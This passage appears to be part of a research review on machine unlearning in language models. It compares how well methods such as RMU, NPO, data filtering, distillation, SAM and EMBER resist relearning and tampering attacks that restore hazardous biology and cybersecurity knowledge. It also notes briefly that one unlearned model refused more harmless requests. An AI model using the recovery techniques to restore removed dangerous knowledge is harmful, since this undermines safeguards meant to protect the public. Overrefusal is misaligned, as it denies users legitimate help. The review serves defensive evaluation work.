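Ataee and Triantafillou attribute the low recovery of their gradient-ascent and gradient-difference models to collapse. Their full results show how misleading the size of a gain can be. In their relearning test, they trained 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B for five passes over 50 documents from the forget set. Three had lost almost no knowledge during unlearning, so they had little to regain. The table shows the other eight. "General" is accuracy on all the MMLU subjects except virology, college biology and computer security.

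| Method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after relearning | General after unlearning | General after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.8% | | 65.7% | |
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% | 64.6% |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 61.4% | 64.6% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| SimNPO | 50.2% | 69.7% | 60.8% | 65.1% |
| DPO | 64.1% | 69.8% | 64.1% | 65.7% |
| LoKU+FILA | 23.4% | 24.8% | 25.3% | 25.9% |
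| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% | 28.7% |
| Gradient difference | 24.7% | 27.2% | 24.0% | 25.7% |

Averaged over biology and cybersecurity, the RMU model regained 27 points and the DPO model only 6. The DPO model had less to regain because it had lost so little. On biology, all five models that still worked finished within about a point of the original. The smaller gain is therefore not evidence that DPO's effect lasts longer, which would count against the claim that fluent methods hide more, since DPO trains the model toward a preferred reply.

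The bottom three models could no longer answer multiple-choice questions on any subject, and relearning did not restore that ability. Gradient ascent had also reduced Zephyr-7B to guessing on both biology and general subjects, but that model regained 16.5 points after the same relearning.

### One method with different targets

In both comparisons, the methods differ from one another in many ways at once. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang and colleagues used a single method and changed only its target direction, retuning the strength of the push. They pushed Zephyr-7B's hidden states on forget-domain text in a random direction or in a direction for truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal. The resulting models tended to show the chosen trait outside the forget domain. For instance, the refusal model turned down more harmless requests.

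The choice of direction also affected the quality of the writing. A separate language model compared pairs of replies to WMDP questions for grammar and meaning, regardless of correctness. It often rated replies higher when the method used a meaningful direction than when it used a random one. The study therefore comes close to comparing a more fluent and a less fluent form of the same method.

Dang and colleagues then tried to recover the knowledge. These are the results on the biology questions, where the original model scored 63.9%.

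| Direction | After unlearning | Fine-tuned on five forget-set examples | Some weights deleted | Unlearning direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.8% | 59.0% | 57.2% | 62.8% |
| Truthfulness | 29.7% | 25.3% | 56.1% | 62.8% |
| Positive sentiment | 26.5% | 29.1% | 49.9% | 63.8% |
| Refusal | 26.2% | 44.8% | 47.6% | 62.5% |

The last column shows the scores after subtracting the average difference between the unlearned model's hidden states and the original's. This brought all four versions back to within about a point and a half of the original, so none of them had lost the knowledge.

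The random version recovered the most after fine-tuning on five examples. It should have recovered the least if fluency made knowledge easier to bring back. Damage probably explains part of the truthfulness version's result, since its MMLU score fell from 54.9% to 47.4% during the fine-tuning. The sentiment and refusal versions improved on MMLU, so damage doesn't explain their results. Five examples from the cybersecurity forget set produced a similar pattern. They can't have taught the random version biology, but they raised its biology accuracy to 58.1%, while the other three versions stayed below 35%.

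The advantage disappeared with more examples from the forget set or from closely related text, when fine-tuning restored the knowledge fully. The meaningful directions seem to have made the knowledge slightly harder to restore and the models somewhat better at writing, without removing any of the knowledge.

### Other differences between the methods

Methods differ in several ways that could produce a link between fluency and recovery, or conceal one. The hardest difference to see is the strength of unlearning. Multiple-choice accuracy stops falling once a model is guessing, but training can go on changing the weights. Two models that both score 25% may therefore have changed by very different amounts after they began to guess. The eight models that Che and colleagues report all scored between 24% and 32% after unlearning, but these similar scores don't show that unlearning was equally strong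 in each.

The choice of which weights to train may matter more than fluency. Che and colleagues followed each method's original design, so they trained low-rank adapters for ELM, representation rerouting and gradient difference, and the model's own weights for the other five. The three adapter methods have the three highest accuracies after tampering, which would happen once in 56 times if the eight results were in random order. Hu and colleagues had already found that unlearning with adapters is easier to reverse. The pattern is only suggestive, because patterns are easy to find in a small table and rerouting's accuracy was only one point above representation noising's. Still, the use of adapters could explain why ELM and a model that could hardly write at all are both in the top three, which fluency can't explain.

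How much a method changes the model matters too, but it is difficult to measure. Ataee and Triantafillou start from the sensitivity of each weight,

Fᵢ = average of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²,

where L is the model's loss on a text and θᵢ is the weight. Fᵢ is large if a small change to the weight would strongly affect how well the model predicts the text. They then compare the sensitivities before and after unlearning:

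shift = ‖F_before − F_after‖ / ‖F_before‖.

Across the 11 models, a larger shift on forget-domain text went with more recovery (a rank correlation of 0.65), but this includes three models that had forgotten almost nothing and so had almost no shift and nothing to recover. For the five models that had forgotten something and still worked, the published figures give a rank correlation of −0.3, which is no evidence of a link in so small a group. The overall correlation is therefore weak evidence against Xu and colleagues, who found less recovery in models whose hidden states had moved further. The shift on general text is more useful, because it can help an evaluator spot models whose low recovery may only mean collapse. It was between 11% and 15% in the three collapsed models and no more than about 2% in the five working ones.

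Even when two methods both train on refusals, a difference in general damage can affect how much knowledge is recovered. Fan and colleagues ranked IDK+AP above DPO for overall robustness, but IDK+AP did much more harm to the model's other abilities. Damage can also look like deeper forgetting. When they rounded an RMU model's weights to 4 bits, its score on questions about the Harry Potter books, which it had been trained to forget, fell from 24.4 to 8.2. Its score on questions about knowledge it was meant to keep also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8, so the rounding had probably just made the model worse at answering.

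The amount of fine-tuning also affects the result. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a test in which an unlearned model relearned two of five forgotten topics and then answered 60 questions on the other three. It got 3 right after 200 fine-tuning steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. A short test therefore can't distinguish a method that removes knowledge from one that only slows down relearning. But longer training also gives a model more time to learn patterns in the questions, so the extra correct answers may not all come from old knowledge.

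Whether there is anything to recover can depend on the base model. In the tests by Ataee and Triantafillou, RMU more than halved Llama-3.1-8B's biology accuracy but left Qwen3-32B at 83.0%, slightly above its original score, so relearning added almost nothing to the Qwen model. The forget set also matters. Fan and colleagues found that rounding to 4 bits raised an NPO model's score on forgotten Harry Potter questions from 2.1 to 30.3, but an NPO model trained to forget hazardous knowledge stayed at 28% on WMDP.

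### An experiment that would isolate fluency

To test whether rewarding fluent text causes knowledge to be hidden and not removed, researchers would have to train the same base model twice with the same method, once with the fluency term and once without it. Both runs should change the same layers and use the same kind of adapter. ELM is a good candidate because its fluency term is a separate part of the loss. The base model would have to be a small one, such as Zephyr-7B, because ELM's larger models stayed fluent without the term.

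The next step is to match the two versions on forgetting and on general ability. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) matches models by saving a checkpoint after every pass through the training data, relearning each one, and comparing only those with nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten questions and similar loss on Wikipedia text. With checkpoints matched this way, adding a term called MCU still lowered accuracy after relearning. A study of fluency would also need to confirm that the matched models differ in reverse perplexity on forget-domain prompts. It could add a measure that keeps changing after accuracy reaches chance, such as the probability of the right answer.

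They would then fine-tune both versions and a retain model on the same data, which would exclude the tested facts, and repeat this with several amounts of training and several random seeds. Using invented facts, as TOFU does, would make the retain model practical to train. The share of knowledge left in each version is the gap between its score and the retain model's, divided by the gap between the original model's score and the retain model's. For example, if that share were 70% with the fluency term and 40% without it, the term would have left 30 percentage points more of the knowledge recoverable. If the share were about 70% in both cases, the term would have changed how the model writes but not how much knowledge it hides.

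The version without the fluency term might do worse in this test only because it writes badly. Scoring the probability of the right answer would help check for this, as would briefly training both versions on unrelated text until they write equally well. The researchers should also check that both versions learn new facts at the same speed.

No published study seems to have run this whole experiment. Gandikota and colleagues removed ELM's fluency term but did not test the resulting models with relearning. Dang and colleagues tried to recover the knowledge, but they changed the direction of the hidden states rather than a fluency term, and they did not match their versions on general ability.

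Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, ran a similar comparison for another term, which pushes the hidden states of forget-set text away from those of retained text. They added it to three methods, used them to make Llama-3.2-3B forget some of the TOFU authors, and then trained each model again on 40 forget-set examples. They computed a recovery score from how far and how fast the probability of the forgotten answers returned. Adding the term lowered this score from 0.383 to 0.130 for gradient difference, and by about 0.10 on average over three runs for SimNPO. It made little difference for NPO, which hardly recovered even without it.

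The added term made the output less coherent at its standard weight. Tang and Khanna report that it made the output more coherent at 0.3 times that weight. Since the term does not reward fluent text, these results can't show what a fluency loss would do.

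## Fluent models that lack the knowledge

A language model that was never trained on text about a novelist can still write fluent sentences about her, because it learned to write from other text. Those sentences may get every fact wrong or state that the model has no information about her. Maini and colleagues built TOFU to find methods that make a model behave as if it had never trained on the forget data, and such a model is usually fluent. In tests by Mekala and colleagues, the retain model, which was trained without the forget data, gave the most sensible answers. An unlearning method meant to imitate such a model therefore has to aim for fluent text.

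By the same standard, gibberish is a failure. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) measures how much the answers of different TOFU models overlap with the correct ones. Its proposed method came closest to the retain model when the forget set was 5% or 10% of the authors. Older methods scored far lower because most of their replies were nonsense. Gibberish also reveals that somebody has altered the model, and on which subject. If a company deletes a woman's data at her request and its chatbot then writes gibberish only about her, an outsider can guess that she made the request.

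This argument removes one reason to suspect that fluent models still contain the knowledge, but it doesn't show that anyone has removed knowledge from a model and kept it fluent. To show that, we need models that write well and also resist attempts to recover the knowledge.

### Training without the dangerous text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to dangerous biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used another language model to list key terms from the WMDP forget set and dropped every document containing two or more of them. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, they used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the final stage and restored about half of them. The resulting models are close to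 retain models for WMDP, which most other studies of this benchmark lack.

They also found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, so a model that knows no biology could score far above the 25% expected from guessing. To reduce this problem, they left out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version of the test, they didn't show the options and instead compared the probabilities the model gave to each full answer. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on this version.

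O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP forget set for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood this fine-tuning much better than models protected by representation rerouting, which scrambles hidden states on hazardous text. They estimated that filtering gave more than ten times the resistance of earlier methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid representation rerouting but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. Harmless text can restore access to knowledge only if the model has already stored it.

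The filtered models could still use biology that they were given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, as the unfiltered model did, but the models with representation rerouting still did badly. Giving a model the missing fact and checking whether it can use it may therefore help distinguish missing knowledge from disruption. The filtered models' ability to use supplied facts is also a safety weakness, because a model with a search tool could look up the facts it lacks. Combining filtering with representation rerouting helped, but no model resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract.

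The evidence that these models are fluent is indirect. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests, including one where the model has to predict the last word of a passage. But O'Brien and colleagues did not train them as chatbots or measure how well they write about biology.

O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the WMDP forget set as fluent but false text, which they mixed into the final stage of training. This made the models slightly slower to learn the real material later, but it often raised their scores on the biology questions. They suspect that the false text made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better. Unlearning methods that train on plausible wrong answers may carry a similar risk.

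Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, but it requires training a new model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker. Good training data may be a bigger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

### Ignorant models that write badly

A model that never learned a subject does not always write fluently about it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on data without medical content. In the strictest version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder and didn't train the model to predict it. On medical text, the largest of these models did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent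 to using one thirtieth of the computing power.

They then trained the largest models as chatbots and had another language model grade their answers to common health questions. Removing medical tokens made these answers three to four times less coherent and 10 to 20 times less correct, while answers to ordinary requests hardly changed. Some of the health answers were fluent but false, such as a claim that dry lips can be a symptom of heart disease. Others became incoherent, such as one that called bone cysts a type of bacteria and then repeated "bacteria" over and over.

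Gibberish is therefore good evidence of damage when the forget set covers 20 invented authors, but weaker evidence when it covers a whole field. A model that was never trained to produce medical words may write badly about medicine because it lacks medical knowledge. Larger models might do better. Among the filtered models, those trained with whole medical documents removed kept the most medical knowledge and wrote more coherently.

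Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. At the largest size, the model trained without medical tokens needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the RMU model, and the one trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many. The RMU model had more hidden medical knowledge than either filtered model, although it started out much worse at predicting medical text. Its loss fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models improved gradually.

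### Why copying outputs can leave knowledge behind

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a knowledgeable model becomes ignorant when it is trained to copy the responses of an ignorant model, one trained only on filtered text.

They trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a retain model on the English alone. The bilingual model then learned to copy the retain model's predictions on both languages. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

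KL = Σ P_retain(x)·log[P_retain(x)/P_student(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens x. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. A third model, which started from random weights, learned to copy the same predictions. In both cases the loss fell close to zero, so the two students ended up behaving almost exactly like the retain model.

Lee, Foote and colleagues then fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had previously been trained on Korean relearned it quickly, while the student that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the retain model. They got the same result with models made to unlearn multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

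Like other losses that depend only on outputs, this one doesn't push a model to erase its knowledge of Korean once it has stopped using it. The student with random weights starts with no knowledge of Korean and learns none from the retain model's predictions.

This is a serious problem for the diagnostic reading of the claim about fluency. One student had kept much of its knowledge and the other had never had it, but nobody could have told them apart by their outputs on this kind of text. Both students had the same ideal target and differed only in their starting weights, so the choice of target can't explain why one of them still had the knowledge.

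### Distilling an unlearned model

In practice, developers don't have the retain model to copy, but they can use ordinary unlearning to make an imperfect substitute. Lee, Foote and colleagues made models forget with gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens on forget-set text. They then trained a new model with random weights to copy each unlearned model through distillation. The copies relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

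How much distillation helps depends on how well the first step works. In the arithmetic test, the RMU model got only 62% of the retained problems right and still solved 6.8% of the forgotten ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt model. Distillation helped the RMU model less than it helped the MaxEnt model.

Distillation alone doesn't make a model fluent. A student that copies MaxEnt's predictions on Korean text should produce random tokens in Korean, as its teacher would. Copying a model unlearned with a fluent target, such as AltPO's plausible false answers, might produce a student that is fluent and lacks the knowledge, but Lee, Foote and colleagues did not try this. They measured quality by the loss on English text and accuracy on the retained arithmetic, which show whether general ability survived but not whether the models wrote well about the forgotten subject.

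Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so they also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It starts from the unlearned model and damages its weights:

θ_new = (1 − α)·θ_unlearned + α·β·N.

Here N is a set of random weights, α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, each new weight is 40% of the old one plus 6% of a random one. The damaged model then learns to copy the undamaged one until it recovers at least 95% of its performance on retained material or has gone through the training data once.

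More damage made relearning harder but took longer to repair. For Korean, robustness increased roughly linearly with the computing power used, and even an α of 0.2 made a visible difference. For arithmetic, α had to be at least 0.55 to help much. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as training on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computing power. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

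UNDO did less well on WMDP. With an α of 0.25, it made MaxEnt and RMU harder to reverse on Gemma-2-2B, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Other methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and general ability. Lee, Foote and colleagues think they trained the damaged model on too little text, only 0.015% of the amount used in its original training.

A student may also learn knowledge that its teacher was supposed to keep hidden. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) studies teachers that memorised random labels, which follow no pattern. Students trained on the teacher's full set of probabilities for some of the examples did better than chance on others they had not seen. A simple linear teacher shows how this is possible. If its logit for an input x is w·x and w has 1,000 unknown numbers, the logits for 1,000 independent inputs are enough to work out w,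 and with it every other label the teacher memorised. The same study found some leakage from a fine-tuned GPT-2. The slow relearning in the Korean and arithmetic tests suggests that little leaked there, but a teacher that hides its knowledge less well might pass more of it on.

### Training against small changes in the weights

The remaining methods keep the original model and try to make relearning slower. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* uses sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, which looks for weights where the loss stays low even if someone changes them slightly. For unlearning, it replaces the forget loss ℓ_f(θ) with its worst value nearby,

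max ℓ_f(θ + δ), for all changes δ of length at most ρ.

At each step, the method moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that would undo the unlearning fastest. It calculates the gradient of the forget loss there and uses that gradient to update the original weights. The table gives Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions after one pass of fine-tuning on 20, 40 or 60 examples from the forget set.

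| Method | MMLU | After unlearning | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% |
| NPO + SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% |
| Gradient difference | 43% | 27% | 55% | 63% | 64% |
| Gradient difference + SAM | 46% | 28% | 35% | 55% | 56% |
| RMU | 57% | 34% | 61% | 63% | 64% |
| RMU + SAM | 57% | 34% | 58% | 59% | 60% |

SAM made NPO and gradient difference much more resistant to fine-tuning on 20 examples, but fine-tuning on 60 restored most of the lost accuracy. It helped RMU only slightly, perhaps because RMU changes three layers while fine-tuning can change them all. The knowledge was evidently still in the weights, and SAM made it somewhat harder to recover.

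These models are also poor examples of fluent forgetting. The only measure of general ability the study reports for them is MMLU, which doesn't test writing. In the printed replies to biology questions, the NPO model with SAM produced only "n n n n n", with or without an attack prompt. So SAM can make models that produce gibberish more robust, but these results don't show that it does the same for fluent ones.

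Lee, Foote and colleagues found smaller benefits from SAM. In their Korean and arithmetic tests, models trained with it lost much of their resistance under longer fine-tuning.

### Editing the embeddings

Most unlearning methods change a model's middle layers. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, argue that some knowledge survives in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. Their method, EMBER, breaks the embeddings of a set of tokens down into shared features. If Z holds the features and Y says how much of each one a token contains, the embedding of token t is approximately

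e_t ≈ Σᵢ Y(i,t)·zᵢ.

A language model picks out the features that belong to the forgotten concept, and EMBER subtracts them from the tokens specific to that concept. For Harry Potter, this is meant to remove what "Hogwarts" shares with other words from the series. The edit affects at most 0.14% of the vocabulary.

Suslik and colleagues added EMBER to three methods that edit the middle layers: RMU; CRISP, which suppresses internal features linked to the concept; and SNMF, which finds such features by factorisation and removes them from the weights. They tested 18 concepts, from golf to the Second World War, with four-choice questions. To test relearning, they fine-tuned the models on paragraphs about each concept that didn't directly give the answers. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and include AlpacaEval scores, which measure how well a model follows general instructions and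 how fluently it writes.

| Method | AlpacaEval | Similar subjects | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.96 | 92% | 84% | |
| RMU | 1.95 | 78% | 23% | 70% |
| RMU + EMBER | 1.90 | 82% | 22% | 47% |
| CRISP | 1.92 | 77% | 37% | 76% |
| CRISP + EMBER | 1.91 | 79% | 27% | 52% |
| SNMF + EMBER | 1.92 | 76% | 29% | 35% |

Adding EMBER to RMU cut accuracy after relearning from 70% to 47%, which reduced the model's remaining advantage over guessing by about half. The combination with SNMF did best, but it lowered accuracy on questions about similar subjects by 16 points. On Gemma-2-2B, EMBER lowered accuracy after relearning from 56% to 47% for RMU and from 55% to 42% for CRISP. When Suslik and colleagues added SAM to RMU and CRISP, accuracy after relearning changed by only about a point.

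The AlpacaEval scores fell by at most 0.05, but those prompts rarely involve the forgotten concepts, so Suslik and colleagues also asked the models about the edited words in unrelated contexts. After forgetting Harry Potter, a Gemma model still wrote correctly about Prince Harry, and its reply to a question about the main character of Harry Potter was a polite request for more context. After forgetting Valentine's Day, a Llama model described the scent of a rose normally but got stuck in a loop when asked for a romantic film. Incoherent replies were more common for words closely tied to the forgotten concept, including after methods that didn't edit the embeddings.

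EMBER may work partly by cutting the connection between a word and the information about it in later layers. Suslik and colleagues note that edits to English tokens would not suppress the concept when someone refers to it in another language, which suggests that at least some of the knowledge is still there. They also had no retain model. A model that never had the knowledge might get 35% of the questions right after reading related paragraphs, so the best combination could be closer to removal than its score suggests, but this test can't show whether it is.

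### Adding fluency after removal

A model that lacks knowledge of a subject can still learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered chatbots to decline health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model with no training on medical tokens can easily recognise them as unfamiliar, and that this is enough for it to learn when to refuse.

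These refusals could be identical to those of a model trained with IdkNLL, which learns to say "I don't know" while most of the facts stay in its weights. The filtered model, however, lacked the knowledge before it learned to refuse. So fluency is compatible with removal, but whether a fluent model lacks the knowledge depends on how it became fluent.

The best evidence that knowledge from a model's original training has been removed comes from training a new model or rebuilding much of an old one. Methods that need less computation may be enough for facts a model learned in brief fine-tuning, since a model unlearned with AltPO gave fluent false answers and scored close to the retain model on Lee, Kim and Jo's depth score. SAM and EMBER also need far less computation than retraining, but they give only partial protection.
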